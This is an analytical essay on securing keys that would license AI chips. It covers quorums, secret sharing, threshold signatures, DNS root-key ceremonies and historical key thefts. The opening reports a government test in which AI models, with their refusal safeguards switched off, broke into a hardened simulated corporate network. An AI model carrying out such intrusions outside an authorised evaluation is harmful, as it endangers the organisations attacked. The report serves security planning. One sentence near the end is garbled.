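By 2026 a licensor also has to plan for intruders who use AI systems to carry out attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network named Zero Energy, with strong defenses and no deliberate way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would get through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed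 run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The models started with no passwords and had to gain administrator control of the Windows computers in the company's research division. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the safeguards that make the public models refuse such work. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and some of Windows' defenses for stored passwords were off. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security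 team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. AISI, however, expects that better tools, more money or human help would improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling" in a quote from The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

For a licensor, the result matters more for the computers around an HSM than for the HSM itself. An attacker with administrator control of the network couldn't extract the key, but DigiNotar's intruder had roughly that much control when the company's HSM signed false certificates. An attack that works 12 times out of 12 would also probably work on every key holder with a similar network, and attacking five of them would cost $840 at the median price.

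Real AI-assisted attacks have been less inventive so far. The National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in them since September 2026, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the attackers exploited known weaknesses. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

### An offline root above short-lived keys

If a single licensing key signs every license, it has to be available all day, and so does the network connection that leads to it. Certificate authorities usually avoid exposing their most important key this way by having two layers of keys. A licensor could copy them:

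1. The chip stores the public half of a root key. The private half stays in an HSM that never touches a network, inside a vault.
2. A few times a year, officials activate that HSM and sign certificates for a set of issuing keys, which are licensing keys with a short life.
3. The issuing keys sit in HSMs on a network and sign licenses automatically.
4. Each license travels with the certificate of the key that signed it, and the chip checks both signatures.

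The certificate can limit an issuing key to one batch of chips, a maximum allowance and a range of license numbers. With 100 batches and a new key for each batch every week, the root would have to sign 5,200 certificates a year, or 1,300 at each quarterly session. The licensor should keep each issuing key offline until the week it is needed, because otherwise a thief could steal three months of keys in one break-in.

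Unlike putting ten spare public keys in each chip, this arrangement lets the root certify replacements indefinitely. It doesn't solve the problem of diverted chips, though, because anyone who steals an issuing key can attach its genuine certificate to every forged license. In Petrie's firmware design, the range of license numbers would eventually run out. But his main security blocks have no clock and no permanent memory, so they would accept the old certificate forever unless a designer added both a counter and a limit tied to it.

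The root's HSM needs careful handling even in a vault. Officials normally activate it with smart cards, which should go back into separate safes afterward. The HSM should erase the key if somebody opens the case. It should also count its signatures so officials can compare the count with their records.

HSMs also age. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, by staff of two organizations that run the internet's naming system, describes how they abandoned a new root key from 2023 because its HSMs had reached the end of support. They could do this because nobody depended on the key yet. A licensor whose public key was already in the circuits of a million chips would have to move the private key to new HSMs instead. HSM makers often allow encrypted copies to move only between their own devices, so the licensor should test the move to another make before selling the first chip. A thief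 could also try to use any feature that lets the key move.

### Three ways to share the power to sign

A quorum requires at least *k* of *n* holders to take part, so bribing one official or burgling one building isn't enough to sign a license. Petrie's firmware paper leaves open how several regulators would sign together, and the main methods differ in who could cheat.

With separate signatures, each holder has an ordinary key pair, and the chip requires valid signatures from any *k* of the *n* holders. No machine contains more than one holder's key. The signatures also show who approved a license, so after a forgery investigators would know whose keys to examine. The drawback is extra work for the chip, which under a 3-of-5 rule has to store five public keys, check three signatures and make sure they come from three different holders. If a holder leaves or loses its key, the chip can't accept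 a replacement unless somebody can change the chip's list of public keys.

Secret sharing splits a private key into *n* pieces, any *k* of which are enough to rebuild it. The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, makes the key the value of a curve at position 0. For a 2-of-3 rule, the curve is a straight line. Suppose the key is 7, the randomly chosen slope is 3, and every result is replaced by its remainder after dividing by 11. The line then has the values 10, 2 and 5 at positions 1, 2 and 3, and each holder gets one of them. The first two holders can subtract their values to find the slope (2 − 10 is −8, which is the same as 3 here), then subtract the slope from 10 to get 7. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can have any value at position 0. A rule that requires three holders uses a parabola, and larger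 quorums use more complicated curves.

Secret sharing puts the whole key on one computer when somebody first splits it, and again whenever the holders rebuild it to sign something. Whoever controls that computer can copy the key and sign without the holders from then on. A dishonest holder could also spoil the reconstruction with a false piece, unless the scheme includes a way to check the pieces. Secret sharing is therefore a poor way to run a key that signs every day, though it suits a backup that officials hope never to use.

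Threshold signing avoids rebuilding the key. Each holder's machine computes part of a signature, and anyone can combine the parts. For example, the toy RSA key from earlier, with modulus 33 and secret exponent 7, produced the signature 16 for a message that condensed to 4. The exponent can be split by giving 3 to one holder and 4 to another. The first computes 4^3, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33, and the second computes 4^4, which leaves 25. Multiplying 31 by 25 gives 775, which leaves 16, the same signature as before. This version needs both holders, but combining it with Shamir's curves allows any *k* of *n* holders to sign.

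Threshold signing produces one ordinary signature, which the chip checks with one public key, so it adds nothing to Petrie's small circuits. But the signature doesn't show which holders took part. The holders should generate the key jointly, because if one computer generated it and then split it, that computer's operator could have kept a copy. Threshold-signing software is also complicated, especially for ECDSA, the elliptic-curve algorithm that Petrie chose. In 2023 Fireblocks, which stores cryptocurrency for institutions, disclosed flaws in widely used threshold-signing software that could let one corrupt participant recover the entire key.

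Whichever method the licensor uses, *k* holders can produce an illegitimate license, either by colluding or by unknowingly approving a request that somebody falsified before it reached them. Separate signatures look like the best choice for the root if the chip has the resources to check them, because the root signs rarely and its key is hard to change. A security block could check several signatures in turn with the same circuit. Threshold signing fits the issuing keys better, because they have to sign quickly and the licensor can replace them if the software turns out to be flawed.

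### How much a quorum helps

Let *p* be the chance that an attacker compromises any one holder within a year, and assume for now that the holders' fates are independent. The chance that the attacker compromises at least *k* of *n* holders is

P(theft) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders from *n*. With *p* = 5% and a 2-of-3 rule, this is 3 × 0.05^2 × 0.95 + 0.05^3, or about 0.73%.

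A quorum can also lose its key through fires, deaths and broken equipment. That happens when fewer than *k* working holders remain, which means at least *n* − *k* + 1 have failed. If each holder has a chance *q* of losing its share for good, the formula is the same apart from the starting point:

P(loss) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *q*^*i* × (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *n* − *k* + 1 to *n*

Some flaws would expose every holder at once, such as a bug in an HSM they all use. If the chance of such a flaw is *c*, the total chance of theft is *c* + (1 − *c*) × P(theft). The table uses illustrative values of *p* = 5%, *c* = 2% and *q* = 1%, because nobody has measured the real ones for holders of this kind.

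| Holders who must take part | Theft, if holders are independent | Theft, with a 2% common flaw | Loss of the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 6.9% | 1% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 2.1% | 0.001% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 2.0% | 0.003% |

If the holders are independent, going from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 cuts the risk of theft by about five-sixths. With the common flaw, it cuts the risk by less than a quarter, and adding more holders can't bring the risk below 2%. Requiring every holder to sign is also a bad idea, because losing one share would then disable the key.

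Using different equipment would reduce the risk of theft more than adding holders. Suppose the five holders in a 3-of-5 quorum buy HSMs from three makers, with no maker supplying more than two, and each make has an independent 2% chance of a serious flaw. A flaw in one make exposes at most two holders, and the total risk of theft falls from 2.1% to 0.8%. With five makers it falls to 0.3%. Two makers wouldn't help much, since one would have to supply at least three of the HSMs. The same reasoning applies to operating systems, threshold-signing software, and contractors with administrator access. The AISI result makes this more pressing, because the same model could breach five copies of one well-designed network in the same week.

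A quorum also gives less protection over time, because an attacker can steal one share this year and another the next. If each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share to a thief each year, and nobody changes the shares, the chance that a thief has three of five after five years is 8.0%. With secret sharing or threshold signing, the holders can replace their shares without changing the key. In the example above, they would pick a new slope for the line but keep its value at position 0. If they do this every year and destroy the old shares, the five-year risk falls to about 0.6%.

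A flaw in the signature algorithm would affect all holders, whatever equipment they bought. This concern has become less remote. On 2 December 2026, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that US security agencies had warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The same week, Anthropic published a new approach to the mathematics behind two standards meant to withstand quantum computers, one of which, ML-DSA, is a signature scheme. *AI Fear* (Free Press Journal) reported that outside experts considered the approach very far from a practical attack, and that one said it didn't improve on known attacks against the standards themselves.

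In the advice that accompanied the warning, the NSA stresses being able to replace an algorithm as much as choosing a strong one. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency recommends isolating and monitoring systems that an operator can't fix at once. A licensor can't isolate or monitor a smuggled chip, so a chip with the algorithm built into its circuits would need a second algorithm from the start. The chip could require two signatures on every license, made with unrelated algorithms, so that an attacker would have to break both. This would require a larger circuit, and threshold signing methods are less mature for the newer algorithms.

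### Signing two billion licenses a day

The number of licenses determines whether people can take part in signing them. Petrie's security blocks would need about 23,000 signatures a second for a million chips, so the quorum for that design would have to consist of machines. Even one license per chip per week, which is close to the firmware design, would require about 143,000 signatures a day. Officials who spent a minute on each could sign only 480 in an eight-hour shift.

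Petrie's figure assumes two licenses a day for each block, which may be more than necessary. The same paper recommends licenses that last for days, so that a data center whose connection fails has time to send its requests by satellite or on a storage device. One license per block every three days would reduce the rate to about 3,900 a second.

The licensor could save much more by using hash trees, as public logs do. It could sign only the root hash of a whole batch and send each license with a proof that it is in the tree. The proof takes 640 bytes for a batch of a million licenses. For a batch of a billion, enough to license every block on a million chips, it takes 960 bytes.

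The chip then has to compute a series of hashes as well as check a signature. This is trivial for firmware, but a security block might need an extra circuit. The random number and allowance in Petrie's design are short enough that the block may be able to check their signature without hashing them, so it may not already have a hashing circuit. A compact circuit for SHA-256, a common hash function, takes roughly 10,000 logic gates, about as many as Petrie's signature check. Adding one could therefore double the size of a block, in which case 10,000 blocks would take up about 1% of an H100 instead of 0.5%.

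Batching lets officials sign a million licenses in one short meeting, but they can't tell from a root hash which licenses are in the tree. Each holder would need its own computer, with its own list of permitted chips, to check the batch and recompute the root. The officials' main work would be agreeing on changes to that list. If one chip in a thousand changed owner or status each week, a small staff could reasonably review the resulting 1,000 entries in that time.

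Batching also causes delays for security blocks. In the firmware design, the licensor can sign next week's batch in advance. A security block, however, generates a new random number when it starts up, so a chip that loses power just after a batch closes has to wait for the next one. If officials signed twice a day, a power cut could leave a data center idle for up to 12 hours after the electricity came back. Automatic signers could close a batch every second, which would cut the load from 23,000 signatures a second to one. Machines at several organizations could do threshold signing at that rate, though it is still far too fast for people. Officials could therefore guard the root and set the rules for security blocks, but they couldn't approve the licenses themselves.

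### The internet's root key

The best-known working model of a key under a human quorum is the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into network addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to the answers. Resolvers, the servers that look up addresses for users, can check those signatures through a chain that ends at the root key. *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026), a set of slides for network operators, describes this key as the system's single trust anchor. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the DNS, has managed the key since 2010.

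ICANN uses the two layers described above. The root key signs only a short list of working keys, and a working key signs the data at the top of the DNS. ICANN therefore needs the root key only about four times a year, at ceremonies where it signs the lists for the coming months. Between ceremonies, the key stays offline in HSMs at two guarded sites, in California and Virginia.

Each site has seven outside volunteers from the internet's technical community, and at least three must be present to unlock the smart cards that activate an HSM. A separate group protects the backup. PortSwigger's *Important insights gleaned from first-ever root key roll, says ICANN* describes the backup as divided among seven keyholders. Restoring it takes five of them. ICANN streams the ceremonies live and publishes the script that participants follow, so outsiders can check that nobody did anything else with the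 key.

A 3-of-7 rule is weaker than a 3-of-5 rule by the formula. If each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of theft is 0.38% instead of 0.12%. But three corrupt volunteers would still need to get into the vault to sign anything, and ICANN's staff control the doors and safes there while a camera is running. The volunteers, in turn, protect against dishonest staff.

The ceremonies have had trouble with access. In February 2020 ICANN postponed one for several days because the lock on a safe had failed. Two months later, the volunteers couldn't travel because the pandemic had grounded most flights. Some had sent ICANN the physical keys to their deposit boxes and watched remotely while staff signed enough lists for nine months instead of three. ICANN could do this because its procedures allowed it to sign ahead. It could have signed much less in advance for chips that needed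 fresh signatures every day.

### Two key changes

ICANN has replaced the root key twice. It planned the first change for 2017 but, according to CircleID, postponed it until 11 October 2018. Four days after the change, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported a few problems, which operators seemed to have fixed quickly, and no sign that large numbers of users had lasting trouble.

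For the second change, ICANN published the new key on 11 January 2025, 21 months before it was due to replace the old one. Most resolvers could adopt it automatically. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that a resolver accepts a new root key only if the old one has signed it and the resolver has watched it for at least 30 days. Someone who stole the old key and announced a false replacement would have to keep up the deception for that long. ICANN (2026) nevertheless urged operators in May to check their systems, particularly if they used old software or had entered the key by hand.

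ICANN made the switch on 11 October 2026. Four days later it announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reported a couple of individual complaints. One administrator said that older Ubuntu servers could no longer look up signed domains, which left email undelivered. The owner of an ASUS router said its firmware recognized only the old key. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and to generate a key for a different signature algorithm later that year.

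ICANN replaced a root of trust on equipment that it didn't own and couldn't list, and nearly everything kept working. That is encouraging for planned changes of a licensing key. A licensor would also know more about its chips and could test every chip model.

The 30-day wait would work less well for chips. It protects a resolver because the real root servers keep sending it the true list of keys, and an attacker would have to block that list for the whole 30 days. The owner of a smuggled chip controls everything the chip receives, and could send it a false key for as long as the design required the chip to wait.

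### How much the DNS record proves

Nobody has publicly reported a theft of the DNS root key in its 16 years of use. At the usual 95% confidence level, this rules out only yearly theft risks above about 17%, because a 17% yearly risk would still leave a 5% chance of 16 years without a theft. This calculation assumes that any theft would have been noticed. If half of all thefts stayed hidden, the record would rule out only yearly risks above about 34%.

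The true risk is probably far lower, judging by how the ceremonies are designed. The absence of known thefts adds little evidence for this.

Some thefts probably stay hidden, since Microsoft and most of the companies that answered Kim and colleagues needed outsiders to alert them. Spies have the strongest reasons to stay quiet. When a top-secret NSA network failed in late 2026, Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, thought a faulty update was the more likely cause. He added that Chinese hackers might otherwise "sit there quietly and you'll never know they're there," as ACS's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures* reports. This is an informed opinion, and there is no way to count undiscovered thefts.

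The published cases are also biased in the other direction. Stuxnet, DigiNotar and Storm-0558 are well known because something went wrong, while investigators have no incident to write about when an organization guards a key successfully for 20 years. So a list of famous failures can't show what share of keys get stolen.

Caution is also warranted because attackers have less to gain from the DNS root key than from a licensing key. A thief with the root key would still have to intercept a victim's lookups, many domains don't use DNSSEC, and browsers separately check websites' own certificates. A government that wants to redirect its citizens' traffic has easier options, such as giving orders to local internet providers. A stolen licensing key would be easier to exploit, and it would be worth more because it could unlock thousands of AI chips. Few people may have seriously tried to steal the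 key from ICANN's vault, but a licensor should expect several serious attempts.

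## Whether chipmakers, one government or several should hold the key

A licensor that copied ICANN's vaults and ceremonies would still have to decide who runs them. The main candidates are the chipmakers, a single government, and several governments acting together. Whoever holds the key has to keep it secret, use it as agreed, and persuade chip owners to accept the arrangement.

The rightful holder of a licensing key can do a lot of damage by refusing to sign, so keeping the key secret isn't enough. Suppose a million chips run on 6.6-day licenses that expire at evenly spread times, and the licensor stops issuing new ones. Half the chips would halt within 3.3 days and the rest within the week. Petrie's security blocks, which need two licenses a day, would all halt within 12 hours. A government might withhold licenses to put pressure on another country, and a ransomware gang could cause the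 same halt by locking the licensor's servers.

Longer licenses give honest owners more time to respond if the licensor cuts them off, but they also let smugglers use stolen chips for longer. If every owner held 90 days of licenses, a licensor would need three months to shut down a data center out of hostility or to stop a stolen chip for good reason. Changing who holds the key doesn't remove this trade-off, but it changes who might want to stop the chips and why.

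### Chipmakers

Chipmakers are the most practical choice. They already guard firmware keys, and they run servers that could deliver licenses. In Petrie's firmware design, a regulator has to trust the chipmaker anyway, because anyone with the firmware key can sign firmware that ignores licenses. Giving the licensing key to a second organization would therefore give thieves a second target. If each organization independently had a 5% chance of losing its key each year, the chance that at least one did would be 9.75%. This argument doesn't apply to security blocks, which firmware can't override.

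Petrie nevertheless thinks chipmakers probably shouldn't decide who gets a license, because they have a conflict of interest. The 2024 paper gives the example of bad publicity from turning a customer down, but lost sales seem a more serious problem. If each maker licensed its own chips, customers who wanted to avoid scrutiny would have a reason to buy from the most lenient one. Google, which designs AI chips and trains its own models on them, would be licensing itself. Petrie suggests that a regulator make the decisions and that chipmakers only distribute the approved licenses.

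The congressional inquiry into Nvidia concerns a similar conflict. On 1 December 2026 the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours about how advanced chips had reached China. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Huang denied selling advanced chips to companies that Nvidia believed were diverting them. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. The Justice Department is criminally investigating Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. The government says Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025.

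None of this proves that Nvidia knowingly supplied smugglers. But a licensor often has to refuse a customer on suspicion, and a company that wants the customer's business has a reason not to. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, chairman Tim Scott asked whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia is hiring a chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board, but a licensing office would need to be more independent of the people who sell the chips. Nvidia may not object to leaving such decisions to others, since it has said it trusts Congress and the administration to decide which chips can go to "countries of concern" (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling*).

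It is also unclear how well a chipmaker could protect the key. Hackers stole two old signing keys from Nvidia in 2022, and a licensing key would attract more determined thieves. Security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) expects hostile states to target the source code of any licensing mechanism and the devices of the engineers who write it, and to spend far more on this than anyone spends on breaking into iPhones.

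### The secrets that RSA kept

Intruders who breached RSA in 2011 used the secrets they stole against one of the company's customers. RSA sold SecurID, a small token that displayed a new login code about once a minute. Each token contained a secret number, called a seed, and computed its codes from the seed and the time. The customer's server had a copy of the seed, so it could compute the same code and check that they matched. RSA also kept copies, which let it help customers who lost theirs.

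In March 2011 an RSA employee opened a spreadsheet attached to an email about recruitment. It contained malware, which gave intruders a foothold from which they reached the SecurID data. RSA announced on 17 March that the stolen information could make SecurID less effective, but it didn't say whether the intruders had taken the seeds. In late May the military contractor Lockheed Martin detected an intrusion into its network. On 6 June RSA confirmed that the attackers had used information stolen from RSA, and it offered to replace customers' tokens, of which about 40 million were in use. Lockheed said it had stopped the attack before losing any customer or employee data.

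Lockheed would have been exposed even if it had run its own network perfectly, because the weakness was at its supplier, RSA. For 81 days, RSA's customers also had to judge the danger from a vague warning by RSA, which hoped to keep selling them tokens.

A licensor that uses public-key signatures doesn't have to store a seed for every chip. But a chipmaker that kept copies of device keys, or of the shared secrets in some of Petrie's alternative security blocks, would risk the kind of theft RSA suffered. It would also have the same commercial reasons as RSA to say little afterward, but a licensing scheme needs someone willing to replace the key on suspicion alone.

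### The Clipper chip

A government doesn't depend on selling chips. It can vet the people who hold the key, prosecute them if they misuse it, and use its intelligence agencies to look for forged licenses. It already decides which chips a company may export.

A government's export decisions can change quickly. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. The block affected only future sales, but if the government had held a licensing key, the same policy change could have disabled chips that customers had already bought.

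The US government has tried before to hold the keys to a mass-market device. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let investigators with legal authority listen in. The NSA designed the chip and kept its cipher secret.

Each chip had its own 80-bit key. The plan was to split that key into two components and give one to NIST and the other to a division of the Treasury Department. Combining the components with XOR restored the key. XOR gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match, so the components 0110 and 1101 give the key 1011. Either component alone was a random string that revealed nothing about the key.

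A call worked like this:

1. The two phones agreed on a temporary key for the call.
2. The caller's chip encrypted the temporary key with its own key, and added its 32-bit identifier and a 16-bit checksum. It then encrypted all 128 bits with a key that every Clipper chip shared, and sent them to the other phone.
3. The other phone's chip tested the checksum, and refused to decrypt the call if it was wrong.
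4. An investigator who had intercepted the call could use the shared key to read the identifier. The two agencies would then supply the components of that chip's key, which unlocked the temporary key and the call.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around step 3 that didn't require either agency's component of any key. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so about one random string in 65,536 passes the test. Blaze's equipment could try one every 38 milliseconds and would find a match in about 42 minutes on average. The other chip would then decrypt the call as usual, but an investigator would find gibberish where the identifier and the temporary key should have been. The wait is too long for most phone calls, but not for email.

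Clipper failed mainly because few people wanted it. Civil liberties groups objected to the government's access, and nobody outside government could check the cipher because it was secret. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a phone that the US government could tap. Using the chip was voluntary, and people who wanted encryption could get other products, including free software. The government gave up on Clipper within a few years.

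The case provides little evidence about whether the two agencies could have kept the keys safe, since the program never became a worthwhile target. It does show a weakness in how the government divided the keys. Both holders were executive-branch agencies that answered to the same president, so the split protected against a thief or a corrupt employee much better than against a presidential order.

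### *Keys Under Doormats*

In 2015, after American and British leaders had called for access to encrypted messages, Blaze and 14 other security experts published *Keys Under Doormats*. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Well-designed systems delete each message's key after use, so that a later theft can't expose old messages. Guaranteed access would mean keeping those keys, or some other way to recover them.
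2. An access feature makes a system more complicated, and complicated systems have more security flaws.
3. Whoever stores the access keys becomes a target, because one theft could expose a huge number of people.
4. If one government gets access, others will demand it too, and nobody has a good way to decide which of them should have it.

They concluded that such access would make everyone's data less secure and that governments should publish a detailed design before asking for laws to require one.

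The first premise doesn't apply to chip licensing. A licensing key lets a chip work but doesn't decrypt anything, so a thief can't use it to read a customer's data or copy an AI model. Replacing the key after a theft also helps, whereas a stolen message can't be made secret again.

How far the second applies depends on the design. Each of Petrie's security blocks is small and does one job. A general-purpose processor that monitors everything a chip does and takes software updates would give attackers much more to exploit.

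The third applies in full, but the victims are different. A stolen decryption key harms the people whose messages it opens, while a forged license benefits the chip's owner and harms whoever the rules were meant to protect.

The fourth premise applies more strongly to licensing than to decryption. An American company might design a chip, have it made in Taiwan and sell it to a data center in the United Arab Emirates, and all three governments could claim a say in whether it runs. If each government held a copy of the licensing key, any of them could license a chip that the others wanted stopped, whereas governments that each held a copy of a decryption key could use it without interfering with one another.

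The paper's conclusion therefore applies only in part to chip licensing. The paper gives good reasons to expect objections from other governments and attempts to steal the key, but no reason to think that licensing would expose private data.

### Governments' record with secrets

*Keys Under Doormats* used a theft from the US government as an example. The Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, discovered an intruder in March 2014, watched them for two months and then expelled them. By then a second intruder had entered with a contractor's login, and the agency didn't notice until April 2015. The thieves took background-check records on 21.5 million people and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. American officials blamed hackers in China.

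The NSA, which has much more experience with secrets, lost some of its hacking tools. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools that experts traced to the agency. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix a month before the tool appeared online, but many computers didn't have it. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and disrupted hospitals across Britain. The public still doesn't know how the group got the tools.

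Neither case closely matches a key kept in a hardware security module (HSM). Many employees and contractors had to search the personnel records, and the NSA had to run its tools over networks to use them, but an offline root key needs neither kind of exposure. The cases are better evidence about the computers and people around a key. The stolen background checks covered debts, foreign contacts and past drug use, which would help a spy choose which key holder to bribe or blackmail.

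### China's questions and Nvidia's answer

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts, who supposedly said Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and disabling them remotely. The regulator also mentioned US lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors for remote access or control. A summons isn't normally a penalty under Chinese law, as *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (Geopolitechs, 2025) explains, but this one put at risk sales that Washington had only just allowed.

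The Chinese regulator was reacting partly to a bill that Congress hadn't passed. In December 2025 TRT World reported that Nvidia had developed location software that customers could choose to install, and that the regulator had questioned whether such features could serve as backdoors. A mandatory license signed in Washington would presumably meet much stronger resistance. Leaving the key with Nvidia might not help, because the US government could order an American company to stop signing.

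In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argues that a built-in way to disable chips is a vulnerability that hackers and hostile states will find, that it creates a single point of failure, and that customers would lose trust in American technology. Nvidia rejects the comparison people sometimes make between a kill switch and the feature for wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls that feature. It instead compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

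Nvidia also cites the Clipper chip as proof that built-in access creates weaknesses for adversaries to exploit. The flaw Blaze discovered let users escape government monitoring but didn't expose their calls to anyone, so it better supports a warning about evasion than one about hackers.

The best-known reply defends location checks, not licensing. CAIS Action Fund's fact sheet *The Chip Security Act* agrees with Nvidia that chips shouldn't have kill switches, which the bill doesn't require. It says location checks differ from Clipper because they need no new hardware, they can't read anyone's data, and companies run them openly. A chip license also can't read data, and its design could be public. But security blocks do need new hardware, and Petrie warns against company control.

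People who propose licensing have a partial answer to Nvidia. A chip that stops when its license runs out doesn't need a hidden channel for outsiders to reach it, because the owner delivers each license and can inspect it first. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) also proposes making the whole mechanism open source so that anyone can look for backdoors.

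This deals fairly well with the charges of spying and secret access, but not with the single point of failure, because whoever controls the only licensing key can stop every chip by doing nothing. Nvidia overstates the danger when it lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the things its chips run, since the licensing proposals cover only powerful data-center chips. But hospitals and airports may come to rely on services that run on those chips.

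### Guarantees that several states control

The 2025 paper by Petrie and colleagues is part of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which are supposed to let rival states rely on the same chips. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small computer that controls everything going in and out. The processor could sign statements about the chip's work, for example that training a model used no more than a certain amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules, such as blocking large training runs that lack a license. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would wipe the chip's secrets. This circuit would be kept apart from the processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

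The guarantee processor's rules would be part of its firmware. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose that the processor accept new firmware only if a quorum of authorized parties, such as states, has signed it. The processor would also block the chip unless it regularly received a new version, perhaps every three months. They think some version of this is feasible but expect the work to take several years. A prototype they described in 2024, costing under $5,000 per unit, wasn't meant to meet all the security requirements.

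States would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rivals could review an existing design together, develop a new one jointly, or each supply a guarantee processor for every device. With two processors, the device might lock whenever they disagreed. That would stop one side from using a backdoor to permit forbidden work, but either side's processor could also shut the device down.

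Inspectors could take apart a random sample of finished devices to check that the factory hadn't added an extra public key. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in 1,000. If a manufacturer tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of testing at least one of them would be 63%. For 10,000 devices, enough for the secret project in Petrie's hardware paper, it would be 99.995%. These odds assume that the inspectors would recognize the tampering.

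### The price of a quorum

Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, any *n* − *k* + 1 holders can block a license by refusing to sign, and losing that many shares would disable the key. The table shows the consequences for a key that every chip depends on.

| Rule | Holders needed to license any chip they like | Holders needed to stop every chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
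| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

With two keyholders, no signing rule prevents a holder both from shutting down the other's chips and from licensing its own without limit. If the United States and China each held a share of a 2-of-2 key, either could stop every chip in both countries by refusing to sign. That threat would be more useful to the country with fewer chips, which would lose less by carrying it out. A 1-of-2 rule would remove the threat but let each country license its own chips without limit.

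Adding a third holder solves this in principle. Under a 2-of-3 rule, no single state can license a chor block a license. But the third state would then decide every dispute between the United States and China, which would first have to agree on which state that should be. Adding more holders doesn't help if they are close allies of one side. If the United States, two of its allies and two other states held keys under a 3-of-5 rule, the United States and its allies could license or block any chip without the other two.

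Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. In a system with weighted votes, that takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes. (Their paper gives *n* − *k*, but a state with only that many would leave the others with *k*, which is enough to outvote it.)

A veto over licenses is much more dangerous than a veto over new rules, because the chips stop if the states can't agree to sign licenses, while the old rule stays in force if they can't agree on a new one. If firmware expires every three months, however, a veto over new rules can also stop the chips, because a state can refuse to approve any new version until the old one runs out. Aarne and Petrie describe an especially bad case, in which a state secretly frees its own chips from the mechanism and then refuses to sign updates for everyone else's.

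### Ways to soften a veto

One remedy is for chips to accept a license from any one of several states. This would protect well against sabotage, because a chip would stop only if every state refused to license it. But it would do little to prevent evasion, since a state could license chips that its own companies had smuggled. Thieves would also need only one state's key. If each of five states had an independent 5% chance of losing its key in a given year, the chance of thieves getting at least one that year would be about 23%.

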